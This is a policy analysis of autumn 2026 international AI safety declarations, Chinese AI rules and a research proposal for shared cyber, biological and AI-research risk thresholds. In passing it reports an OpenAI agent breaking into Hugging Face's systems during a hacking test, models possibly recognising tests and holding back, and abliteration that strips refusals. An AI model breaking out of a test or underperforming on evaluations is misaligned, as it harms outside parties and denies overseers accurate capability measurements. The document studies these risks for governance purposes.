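Governments and companies jointly signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has an earlier list with six governments, without Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also names ten companies, including Sakana AI of Japan, which is not on the later list, and four civil society organisations, including SaferAI and Bengio's LawZero. Canada noted that the list was still changing. In the Dutch version, the signers agree on the urgency of results in transparency, incident reporting, risk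 management "and verification", but the Canadian version does not include the last two words.

Only five countries signed both the Call and the Paris Declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Germany, Singapore, Spain and the European Commission were all represented in the Call but are not among the Paris signatories. Britain, France and Japan, which had not joined the Call, signed in Paris. Stanciuc had reported in September that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

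The companies are divided as well. Of the main developers with a Seoul commitment, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both autumn texts open to companies.

| Company | Seoul commitments | White House accord | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
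| MiniMax, Zhipu, 01.AI | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | No | No | No |

The strongest sentence in the declaration commits the signers to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" across a model's life. National authorities would set or recognise those standards and oversee compliance, with independent outside evaluation. The effect depends on the authority. Mistral already has legal duties under the AI Act. The US government has ruled out mandatory clearance by executive order, so the sentence would add little for OpenAI and Anthropic at home. But the commitment isn't limited to a company's home authorities. If Britain's AI Security Institute recognised a standard for testing biological risks, the British government could reasonably ask both companies to meet it.

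A later passage on developers is weaker. In it, developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in ways consistent with existing practices and arrangements. A company that gives evaluators a week with a model could argue that this is its existing practice and that it need not give them longer.

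Developers also commit to having ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. This responds to the summer's incidents, in which models caused harm before release. But the Paris signers did not promise to use these shutdown methods, and they did not repeat the Seoul promise to halt development when safeguards fall short. The commitment also covers only operations within the developer's control, so it excludes copies that other people have downloaded.

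The declaration does address downloadable weights in another passage. Developers acknowledge the risk from "abliteration", a technique for altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. They want to reduce that risk while preserving the benefits of open models, but don't say how. Doing both is hard once users can edit the weights. Removing dangerous material from the training data withstands such edits better than training a model to refuse, but it can make the model less useful to legitimate researchers.

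The plan for evaluation may be the most useful part for a common baseline. Governments, researchers and developers are to build a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. The signers agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository of tests and results. Suppose Microsoft and OpenAI each test how well a model helps novices with a harmless laboratory task. A standard format could require both to report the number of participants, the time allowed and whether the safeguards were on, so that readers could tell whether different results came from the models or from the way the studies were run.

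The signers were more cautious about incidents. They recognised the value of agreeing on how to classify them and of sharing timely information about serious cyberattacks, losses of control and early signs of serious harm, and said they would explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments did commit to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers who raise concerns about systemic risks on reasonable grounds. They also recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Such laws could affect developers more than any reporting scheme, since a company that expected to pay for an accident abroad would have a financial reason to prevent it.

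The Paris signers gave a role to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which connects national bodies that test AI. Such a network can make testing methods more consistent, but it has no power to inspect a laboratory. The signers did not propose a new international institution.

### The United States and China

Neither the United States nor China signed the Call or the Paris Declaration. They have instead discussed AI directly with each other, including at their autumn summits, and have set up the incident hotline that Amodei praised in November.

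A hotline mainly prevents misunderstandings. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. US officials could quickly call to explain what had happened and help the hospital contain the breach. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 for similar reasons, after slow communication had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous.

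A hotline works only if the government making the call learns of the incident in time. California's usual 15-day reporting deadline would often be too late, and its narrow definition of an incident may leave out many break-ins. A shared definition, as Bengio proposed, would therefore improve both the hotline and any wider reporting scheme.

A hotline does not by itself limit what either country's companies build. It would become part of a baseline only if the two governments added duties that apply before an accident, such as common tests or a threshold at which each would inform the other. Verification would be difficult because a government that let foreign experts examine its companies' best models might reveal how far ahead or behind those companies were.

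### Chinese rules and company pledges

Chinese developers are missing from the autumn texts, but they already work under their own rules. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares these rules with European and American ones.

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register models that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and pass a security assessment before release. They have to show, among other things, that the models uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and respect individual rights. A technical standard from April 2025 describes how to test for 31 categories of risk. These rules involve the state earlier than California's law does, but they mostly concern the content of a model's answers. A model could pass by refusing political questions and still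 be capable of helping someone make a weapon.

The Chinese government has recognised the more extreme dangers in other documents. A non-binding framework from the national cybersecurity standards committee covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and guidance updated that September sorts AI incidents into four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues argue that company safety frameworks would fit this system well, because planning tests and safeguards in advance corresponds to its stages of prevention and early warning. They recommend that regulators require both these frameworks and tests for catastrophic risks.

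In December 2024 seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, also made a voluntary pledge to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including by attacking their safeguards. They updated the pledge in July 2025 to mention misuse "in frontier fields", and five companies that had not signed the original signed the new version. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack abilities, but it did not publish the results.

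The closest Chinese counterpart to a Western framework is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published it in July 2025 as an example for developers to adopt. It has "yellow lines", which are early warnings that developers should strengthen protections, and "red lines", beyond which a developer may have to restrict further development or release. Google's alert thresholds work much like the yellow lines.

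| | Chinese rules and pledges | Western frameworks and laws |
|---|---|---|
| Check before public release | Registration and a security assessment for many public services | Mostly the developer's own tests; the EU code usually requires outside ones as well |
| Main subjects of required tests | Content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
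| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | In the Shanghai framework, which companies may adopt | In most company frameworks, at levels that each company chooses |
| Published company framework | Not required | Required of large developers in California, and in New York from January 2027 |

Zhang and colleagues see an emerging global convergence around company frameworks. The evidence for agreement is stronger on which dangers matter than on what companies must do. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI promised frameworks under the Seoul commitments and had not published any. Still, the technical gap looks manageable. For biological risks, the Shanghai framework recommends WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two question sets developed by American researchers. A Chinese and an American laboratory could run both and compare scores without any agreement between their governments, although question sets are a weaker measure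 of real help to a novice than an uplift study.

Leaving out Chinese developers would weaken a baseline more against some dangers than others. To illustrate misuse with invented numbers, suppose ten people a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has a 1% chance of success with an unprotected model and a 0.1% chance with a protected one. If every developer protects its models, the expected number of successes falls by 90%, from 0.1 a year to 0.01. If an equally capable model outside the baseline has no protection and eight of the ten people switch to it, the expected number falls by only 18%, to 0.082.

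However, the models outside the baseline may be less capable. If Amodei's estimate of the gap between American and Chinese developers is right, the main effect of a baseline without China would be to delay a novice's access to a given level of help by up to a year. Governments could use that time to improve the screening of DNA orders or stockpile vaccines, but they would have to do it again for each new generation of models.

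A laboratory that keeps its agents contained reduces the risk of accidents from its own experiments, whatever other laboratories do. A baseline for monitoring and containment would therefore be worth having even if only Western companies adopted it. Competition would still put pressure on it, because companies whose frameworks take rivals into account could cite a Chinese model without safeguards as a reason to relax their own, and politicians worried about losing the lead in AI might support them.

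China is absent from the declarations, but the AI Act still covers its companies that sell frontier models in the EU. Chinese companies could also adopt the tests that come out of the Paris plan.

### Common ground and gaps

All three declarations support independent evaluation and common standards, but their signers disagree about who should be in charge.

| | Call for Control | White House accord | Paris Declaration |
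|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | The US president and six companies | Nine governments and nine companies |
| Testing | Mandatory before deployment | Monitoring during training and deployment | Common evaluation methods and published results |
| Outside checks | Qualified evaluators with sufficient access | An independent auditor or evaluator | Independent evaluation, with qualifications for developers |
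| Common standards | Governments coordinate them | Companies meet to develop them | Governments, researchers and developers build them together |
| Incident reports | Governments share reports of serious ones | No duty mentioned in Mascellino's or Basu's account | Agreement to work towards common classification and faster sharing |
| International body | UN members should explore one | None mentioned in either account | No new body; a role for the existing network of testing institutes |
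| Penalty for falling short | None | None | None |

The biggest omission in both texts is a threshold. The Call asks states to meet when models cross capability thresholds, but neither it nor the Paris text gives one. They also don't state how likely or how severe a catastrophe would have to be before the risk became unacceptable.

The declarations also don't establish who would decide that a model is too dangerous. Even if an evaluator reported that a model's safeguards fail and an independent committee of directors agreed, nothing in the Call or the Paris Declaration would oblige the company to hold the model back. Neither text contains a rule for what a careful company should do when a rival goes ahead with a similar model. Anthropic and OpenAI have given themselves the most freedom in that situation.

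## A proposal for common risk thresholds

The autumn declarations set no capability threshold, so each company still decides when a model has become dangerous. In July 2026, two months before the first declaration, Anterola and colleagues published a method for finding thresholds that every developer could share. They propose a baseline and a common way to measure whether a model has reached it. The four researchers worked in a mentoring programme for AI safety, and their paper has no official standing. Their method produced a proposed minimum for cyberattacks and another for automated AI research, but none for biological weapons.

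### Cyber thresholds that don't match

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic treat cyberattacks very differently in their voluntary frameworks.

| Company | What a model must do to reach the threshold | What the threshold measures |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI | Harm |
| OpenAI ("High") | Remove limits on the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the search for useful flaws and ways to exploit them | Ability |
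| OpenAI ("Critical") | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Ability |
| Anthropic | No threshold | – |

Suppose a new model can break into the networks of mid-sized companies without help. OpenAI could rate the model High on that ability alone. Google would also have to estimate how many criminals would use the model and how much their victims would lose, and it might conclude that the extra harm was not severe. Anterola and colleagues nonetheless think the two thresholds describe roughly the same danger and could share a minimum. OpenAI's Critical level has no counterpart at the other two companies.

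Little has changed since the versions they compared. Google kept its wording in April 2026. OpenAI repeated both definitions in its Frontier Governance Framework in May, adding only that High-level help would go to "small organizations". It still used the old Critical definition for its Astra model in September. Anthropic's policy once listed cyberattacks as a concern without settling on a threshold, but version 3.0 dropped them. The company's separate compliance framework for California still has to cover some cyberattacks.

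The mismatch had consequences in April 2026. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High, added safeguards and started a trusted-access programme. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better on the main hacking test in the paper, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Anthropic restricted the model to selected organisations anyway, so the two companies' conduct differed less than their policies did. But outsiders could compare only OpenAI's response with a published rule, because Anthropic had relied on its own judgement.

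### Expected harm

Anterola and colleagues compare thresholds based on harm with thresholds based on ability by converting both into expected harm, which is yearly attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success. Suppose criminals attempt some kind of attack 10,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. Expected harm is then $200 million a year. If a new model attracts more criminals and makes them more effective, there might be 12,000 attempts a year with a 3% success rate. Expected harm would then be $360 million a year, of which the model added $160 million.

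Of that increase, $40 million comes from 2,000 extra attempts at the old success rate. The higher success rate adds $100 million on the original 10,000 attempts and $20 million on the extra ones. A safeguard that kept only newcomers away from the model would therefore prevent $60 million of the increase and leave the other $100 million.

The idea of limiting expected harm comes from earlier work. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compared capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm directly. A regulator that sets a risk threshold can let companies find the cheapest safeguards that keep them under it, and the rule does not go out of date when better safeguards appear. The regulator also sets the limit before anyone estimates a particular model's risk, which makes it harder to adjust the limit to suit that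 model. Koessler and colleagues also thought risk thresholds could help companies spend safety money consistently across dangers, but conceded that risk estimates alone could do that.

Risk estimates for AI are unreliable, so Koessler and colleagues recommended using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. Anterola and colleagues follow this advice, and do not want anyone to approve or block a release based on their dollar figures alone.

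### The estimate for cyberattacks

The proposal starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. This estimate includes spending on defence as well as direct losses. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion of losses in 2024, but that figure covers only what people reported to it.

Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. They then estimate how many extra attempts a model as capable as Mythos Preview would cause if anyone could use it online, and how many of those attempts would succeed.

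| Kind of attack | Attempts a year without AI | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for account access | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Simple malware | 20 million | 15% | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against smaller firms | 500,000 | 10% | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
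| Ransomware against large firms | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Data theft from large firms | 25,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $6 billion |
| Four kinds of elite attack | About 3,300 | 2–5% | 0.1–1% | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |
| **Total** | | | | | **$67.9 billion** |

For ransomware against large firms, for example, the model causes 5,000 extra attempts, of which 3,000 (60%) succeed at a cost of $4 million each, for a total of $12 billion. The 60% success rate comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network in six runs out of ten.

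Most of the other numbers are the researchers' own estimates. They chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion, so the table is not evidence that simple attacks cause most of the harm.

The calculation also omits harm that the formula should count, because it includes extra attempts but assumes that existing criminals gain nothing from the model. In the invented example, this method would count only $60 million of the $160 million. If existing attackers in the first six rows succeeded as often as the newcomers, the paper's figures would give another $96.5 billion a year, for a total of about $164 billion. This is an upper estimate, since not every criminal would use the model, but existing criminals are likely to be among the first to try it.

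### Multipliers for release conditions

The $67.9 billion applies to open access through an online service. For other release conditions, Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm from each kind of attack by a number that reflects how easily attackers could use the model.

| Release condition | Multiplier for phishing and simple malware | Multiplier for attacks on large firms | Multiplier for attacks on critical infrastructure or whole countries | Added harm a year |
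|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | 2 | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Open online access | 1 | 1 | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Online access with safety filters | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Use inside the company only | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Each multiplier combines the share of attackers who get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can work and how often they escape detection, plus an allowance for leaks. The researchers assume that only about 1% of low-skill attackers would pass the vetting for trusted access. Their multiplier of 0.001 implies that the other factors cut the danger by a further 90%. State hackers can pose as legitimate customers, so vetting excludes hardly any of them.

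The paper takes its $1 billion limit from California's definition of catastrophic risk. Getting from $67.9 billion to $1 billion means cutting attackers' use of the model to about 1.5% of what open access would allow. In the table, vetted access meets that target, but filtered public access misses it by a wide margin.

OpenAI's release of Astra shows how far this proposal differs from relying on a company's own judgement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced on 3 September that the company was releasing Astra broadly, with stronger protections, although the model had reached the Critical level. Initially, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests. If the remaining 8.5% represented attackers' access, OpenAI's other safeguards would have to stop about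 five-sixths of it to meet the 1.5% target. This comparison is rough, because real attackers can keep trying and the test requests are not a sample of real ones. To check whether a company meets the target, a regulator or auditor would need to know how often false identities pass the checks, how often users defeat the filters and how often criminals take over legitimate accounts. Companies do not publish most of this information.

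The $1 billion limit is also a poor match for the estimate because California counts damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a year's total of mostly small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the limit only as a rough guide to scale, but their result depends on it. Only two of their ten kinds of attack, those on critical infrastructure and on whole countries, cause $1 billion or more of harm per success. The paper's figures imply that open access to Mythos Preview would add less than $10 million a year in expected harm from those two, or about one successful attack every 380 years. A government that wanted to prevent catastrophes could accept that risk, but one that wanted to limit cybercrime as a whole could not accept $67.9 billion a year, so the two would need different thresholds.

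The near-zero multiplier for internal use is harder to defend. The formula counts only attacks by people, so for a model that stays inside the company, it covers only insiders and thieves. The Hugging Face breach had no human attacker behind it. OpenAI now treats unauthorised actions by the model as a route to severe harm separate from misuse, and applies safeguards against them during development. A common minimum would also need a rule for such actions.

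### Changing the assumptions

Anterola and colleagues tested how the estimate for open access changes when they vary some of their assumptions. The last two rows of the table use the paper's figures in ways the team did not test.

| Assumption | Added harm a year |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | $67.9 billion |
| Cybercrime costs $100 billion a year without AI | $13.6 billion |
| Cybercrime costs $1 trillion a year without AI | $135.8 billion |
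| The model completes two of ten test runs, like GPT-5.5 | $55.9 billion |
| The model completes no test runs | $49.9 billion |
| AI-assisted defence prevents half the added harm in the first four rows above | $43.1 billion |
| AI-assisted defence prevents all of it | $18.25 billion |
| Extra attacks on large firms succeed 8.4% of the time, not 60% | $52.4 billion |
| Existing attackers succeed as often as newcomers in the first six rows | $164.4 billion |

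The 8.4% figure comes from the same paper. The researchers calculated it by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack on a large firm. They call the sevenfold gap between this figure and the test result an open question.

Their main reply to doubts about the inputs is that the total for open access stays above $1 billion whichever one of these assumptions changes. It would fall to about $0.55 billion with a $100 billion baseline, complete defence against the simpler attacks and the 8.4% success rate, but all three would have to be right at once. The conclusion about vetted access is much weaker, because the estimate ranges from $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion as the baseline changes and depends on multipliers for which the researchers give no source.

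The effect of defence is uncertain because models also help people find and repair flaws. Google recommends only a middling level of security for models that reach its cyber threshold, partly because it thinks automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage from a theft. Anterola and colleagues leave defence out of their central estimate and want it modelled separately.

A bigger problem with using the formula to set a capability threshold is that a model that completes no test runs still adds an estimated $49.9 billion, almost fifty times the limit. This is because the researchers keep their figures for phishing and other simpler attacks unchanged. The formula can compare ways of releasing a strong model, but with these inputs it hardly distinguishes a strong model from a weaker one.

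### The proposed cyber minimum

Anterola and colleagues therefore base their minimum on the test itself. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete the full 32-step attack at all, using a fixed test set-up and at most 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes). No model had done this before 2026. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average but never finished. In April, GPT-5.5 finished twice in ten runs and Mythos Preview six times. The researchers prefer a yes-or-no rule because someone would otherwise have to justify setting the threshold at, for example, a 5% success rate rather than 4%.

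They require the lower end of a statistical confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run can't trigger the rule. But with the exact method they specify, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once, so one success in ten runs would be enough. The number of runs therefore matters. A model that really succeeds 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of triggering the rule in ten runs and a 63% chance in a hundred. The researchers do want the number fixed in advance, which would at least treat companies equally. Requiring the lower end to exceed 5%, for example, would prevent a single success in ten runs from triggering the rule, but GPT-5.5's two successes would not have triggered it either.

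The minimum is also less strict than OpenAI's own practice. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February, although the paper records no complete attacks in ten runs of that model. A baseline may be looser than the strictest company's rule, but this one would have taken effect two months after OpenAI acted.

Anterola and colleagues propose higher levels for models that find unknown flaws on their own and for those that break into well-defended targets. They suggest tests for these levels but set no passing scores. The leading laboratories now need those scores most, because their models have already passed the lowest level. Developers further behind, including those that publish their models' weights, could still use the lowest level to judge when a model needs more protection before release.

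### What the test can show

Completing an attack on a simulated network does not prove that a model could do the same to a real company. Anterola and colleagues accept this and defend the test as the best public evidence available, because it covers a whole attack and others can repeat it. The Hugging Face breach is some evidence that hacking ability carries over from tests to the real world. OpenAI says its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while working on a hacking test.

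The limit of 100 million tokens makes results comparable, but attackers can use more. Success in the test rises with the number of tokens, and the researchers who built it found no point at which the gains stopped. A model that fails all ten runs might therefore succeed with a higher limit.

A model may also do worse if it recognises the test. A completed attack shows that the model has the ability, whether or not it suspected a test, but ten failures may show only that it held back or that the testers did not draw out its full ability. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. The proposed minimum has no margin for such underestimates. It could add one by counting partial progress, so that a model that reliably reached the sixteenth step would trigger closer testing. By the paper's figures, that would have given a warning in February,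 two months before any model completed the attack.

### Why biology has no number

The companies' definitions are most similar for helping a novice make a known biological weapon, but the method produces no threshold for this risk. Researchers can check their estimates for cyberattacks against decades of reported breaches, but sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare in modern times to provide such a record.

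Anterola and colleagues split an attack into stages: planning it, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it for use, delivering it and evading detection. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. In a made-up example, a novice has a 50% chance of planning correctly and a 10% chance at each of three practical stages, so the overall chance is 1 in 2,000. If a model gave perfect advice on planning, the overall chance would rise to 1 in 1,000. If it also doubled the novice's chances at each practical stage, the overall chance would be 1 in 125.

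Tests also measure the practical stages least well. On a set of difficult virology questions, leading models now score about 52% and human experts about 22%, but these scores don't show whether a novice could do the laboratory work. Anthropic's uplift trials, in which participants used the model to write protocols, come closest to a full test. Claude Opus 4 improved their scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and the company reported no margins of error, so the differences may be due to chance. Opus 4.6 may also have recognised the test. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Opus 4.7 had passed the company's lower weapons threshold.

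The paper therefore only describes what a future minimum could look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a computer would combine their estimates thousands of times to reflect their uncertainty. The threshold might apply if the chance of a successful attack doubled in at least a tenth of the results. Anterola and colleagues would count the increase only if it came mainly from acquiring, preparing or delivering the weapon, because they think models already give about as much help with planning as they can.

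That restriction doesn't follow from their formula, in which doubling the chance of success at any stage doubles the total. The perfect planning advice in the example would meet the twofold test, but the rule would exclude it. There may be good reasons to focus on practical skills, including that laboratory robots and design tools are starting to replace them, but regulators would have to justify that choice separately. A consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, is working on better estimates in connection with the EU's AI Act.

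### Measuring the pace of AI research

Automated AI research could make models improve faster than people can prepare for them, which would make every other danger harder to manage. Anterola and colleagues measure this danger by the speed of AI progress, because there is no single kind of attack to count. A company would cross their threshold if a model made AI progress at least five times faster than its earlier trend for at least three months.

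The fivefold figure comes from OpenAI's framework, which defines its Critical level by a model that brings about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". Google refers only to progress "substantially accelerating". Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, which after a year puts the company a year ahead of trend. At five times the usual rate, a company makes fifteen months' progress in three months, which also puts it a year ahead. Anterola and colleagues chose the fivefold threshold because a model has to be more advanced to reach it, so all three companies should be able to accept it as a minimum.

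The proposal measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Between Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's score on its own version of the index rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or about 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16.4 points a year. Progress was therefore 2.66 times as fast as before, well short of five times.

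A company could progress very quickly for a long time without reaching this threshold. At double speed, it would be one year ahead of trend after one year and three years ahead after three, but it would never reach a factor of five. Anthropic's acceleration in the summer, which METR calculated at just under a factor of two, would have fallen far short. A rule based on how far a company had moved ahead of its trend would apply equally to slow and fast accelerations. By that measure, Anthropic gained about seven months between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, compared with the twelve that either threshold implies.

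The comparison needs a fixed starting trend, because if the trend included each new burst of progress, a company could keep accelerating without appearing to break it. The dates also matter, since holding Mythos Preview back for another month would have cut its measured speed by almost a fifth. The researchers would ideally use the date when a model became available inside the company, but outsiders often don't know it.

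A rise in the index also doesn't show that AI caused it, since the company may simply have bought more computing power. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking computing spending and tests of research ability, but add that unusually fast progress may justify stronger safeguards whatever its cause. That is a reasonable argument for a common minimum, but it makes this a threshold for the speed of AI progress in general.

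### Who sets the limit

Anterola and colleagues look for a level that all three companies already accept, which makes agreement on automated research more likely but lets the most permissive company set the minimum. Khlaaf and West (2025) object to this kind of arrangement in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and their main subject is military AI. They argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over decisions about how much risk society should bear, bypassing democratic processes.

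The objection is weaker against the cyber estimate because its $1 billion limit comes from a law, although the law uses it differently. Koessler and colleagues also thought that regulators should ultimately define risk thresholds. A legislature could choose the limit and use the formula to work out what companies would have to prove. Under the paper's central estimate, a limit of $10 billion a year in extra cybercrime would require companies to keep attackers' use of a model like Mythos Preview to about 15% of what open access allows. A limit of $100 million would require them to keep it to about 0.15%.

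## Company frameworks on top of an international baseline

A legislature that set a limit on expected harm would also need someone to measure models against the limit and a penalty for companies that exceeded it. Each arrangement described so far supplies some of these three parts of a baseline.

| Arrangement | What is common | Who verifies | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | A promise to publish a framework with thresholds | The company | Criticism |
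| Anthropic's policy | Nothing binding on others; recommendations for the industry | Anthropic, with outside review of some reports | Criticism |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A duty to publish and follow a framework, a definition of catastrophic risk, and incident reports | State officials, without routine inspections in California | Fines of up to $1 million in California and $3 million in New York for each violation |
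| EU AI Act and code | Duties to test models and reduce systemic risk, with four named dangers | The company, usually outside evaluators, and the AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, or loss of the EU market |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors | Certified auditors; the rest is undecided | Not set out |
| Call for Control | A request for mandatory tests and common standards | Qualified evaluators, and perhaps an international institution | Nothing |
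| White House accord | Four layers of company controls | An independent auditor or evaluator | Nothing |
| Paris Declaration | A plan for common evaluation methods | National authorities and independent evaluators | Nothing |
| Proposal for common thresholds | Measurable minimums for cyberattacks and automated research | Outside auditors, if they get access | Nothing, unless a government adopts it |

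The EU comes closest to a full baseline, but each company still chooses the level at which its model becomes too dangerous. The proposal for common thresholds would set a shared level but lacks enforcement. Anterola and colleagues call their cyber minimum "verifiable now but not yet enforceable", and suggest that the EU's code or a successor to SB 53 could eventually make it enforceable.

### What to share and what to leave to companies

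A duty belongs in the international baseline if a company that defined it for itself could escape the rules or pass harm on to other people. The company can define the duty if outsiders can check the result and the company knows best how to achieve it.

By this test, the rules need a common scope. Under the Seoul commitments, a signer that has fallen behind can argue that none of its models counts as frontier AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that third parties decide which developers must justify the safety of their models, while trying to spare smaller developers. The rules should also cover models that companies use internally, because the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems was unreleased.

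Minimum thresholds have to be shared because much of the harm from a dangerous model falls on people who neither built nor bought it. A company that sets its own limit weighs those people's losses against its own profits.

A common limit means little if companies measure against it differently, so the baseline must also specify the test conditions and the reference date for deciding what counts as added harm.

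Companies need a common definition of an incident and a common deadline for reporting one, because several of them may share the same weakness. If an agent escapes from a test through a flaw in widely used software, other companies need to know within days. A company that decides for itself what counts as an incident has an incentive to define it narrowly.

The baseline should also cover evaluators' access, since an evaluator who sees only what the company selects can hardly contradict it. It could set a minimum testing period, require access to model versions without safeguards, and protect the right to publish. Anthropic already has some useful terms for the outsiders who review its risk reports. They can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, their income shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies, and they may publish criticism if they leave out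 confidential details. Evaluators embedded in the company would have even more access.

Each company can choose its own safeguards. If one company vets its customers and another removes dangerous material from its training data, and both bring the harm below the baseline's limit, the public is equally safe. Companies can also replace a safeguard faster than regulators can rewrite a rule. But this only works when someone can measure the harm that remains. Nobody can yet do that reliably for biological weapons, so a baseline for them would have to name some safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests and a minimum level of security for model weights.

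Companies should also be free to set stricter triggers. A company may know of a danger that the common test misses, or may want to take less risk than the law allows. Its experience with stricter triggers gives regulators evidence for the next version of the baseline.

Internal governance depends on how a company is organised. Anthropic has a trust that can appoint directors, whereas Google DeepMind is part of a much larger listed company, so the same safety committee might have real power at one company but not the other. A regulator can check whether each company follows its own procedures instead of requiring a particular structure. Anthropic plans to commission such a check about once a year, though it will cover only whether the company followed the main procedures, not whether its decisions were good. Unlike other parts of internal governance, protection for staff who report problems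 should be the same across companies, as it already is for developers under California's law.

### One release under both layers

Suppose a baseline forbids releasing a model in any form expected to add more than $1 billion a year in harm. Lab A's framework sets the limit at $300 million, while Lab B uses the baseline limit. Their models are equally capable, and an external evaluator estimates that either would add $600 million a year in expected harm if anyone could use it online.

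Lab B may release its model to the public, but Lab A would break its own framework by doing the same. Lab A therefore offers its model only to vetted customers and blocks the riskiest uses. The evaluator estimates that these restrictions cut the harm to $240 million, 40% of the original figure, so Lab A can go ahead with the restricted release.

A few months later, new evidence shows that attackers succeed twice as often with these models as the evaluator had assumed. The estimate doubles to $1.2 billion for public access and $480 million for restricted access. Lab B has to end public access but can keep serving vetted customers. Lab A has to stop serving even vetted customers, or find stronger safeguards.

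| | Added harm a year | Lab A (limit $300 million) | Lab B (limit $1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public access, first estimate | $600 million | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Restricted access, first estimate | $240 million | Allowed | Allowed |
| Public access, new estimate | $1.2 billion | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Restricted access, new estimate | $480 million | Not allowed | Allowed |

To meet its own limit after the change, Lab A would have to cut the harm to 25% of what public access would cause. Lab B only has to cut it to about 83%.

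At first, Lab A's caution protects few people, because the attackers it turns away can use Lab B's model. The baseline matters more once the estimate doubles. Without the baseline, Lab B could leave its model open, and attackers could do $1.2 billion of harm a year whatever Lab A did. If the same attackers would use either model, restricting both reduces the harm to about $480 million a year, so the baseline prevents about $720 million.

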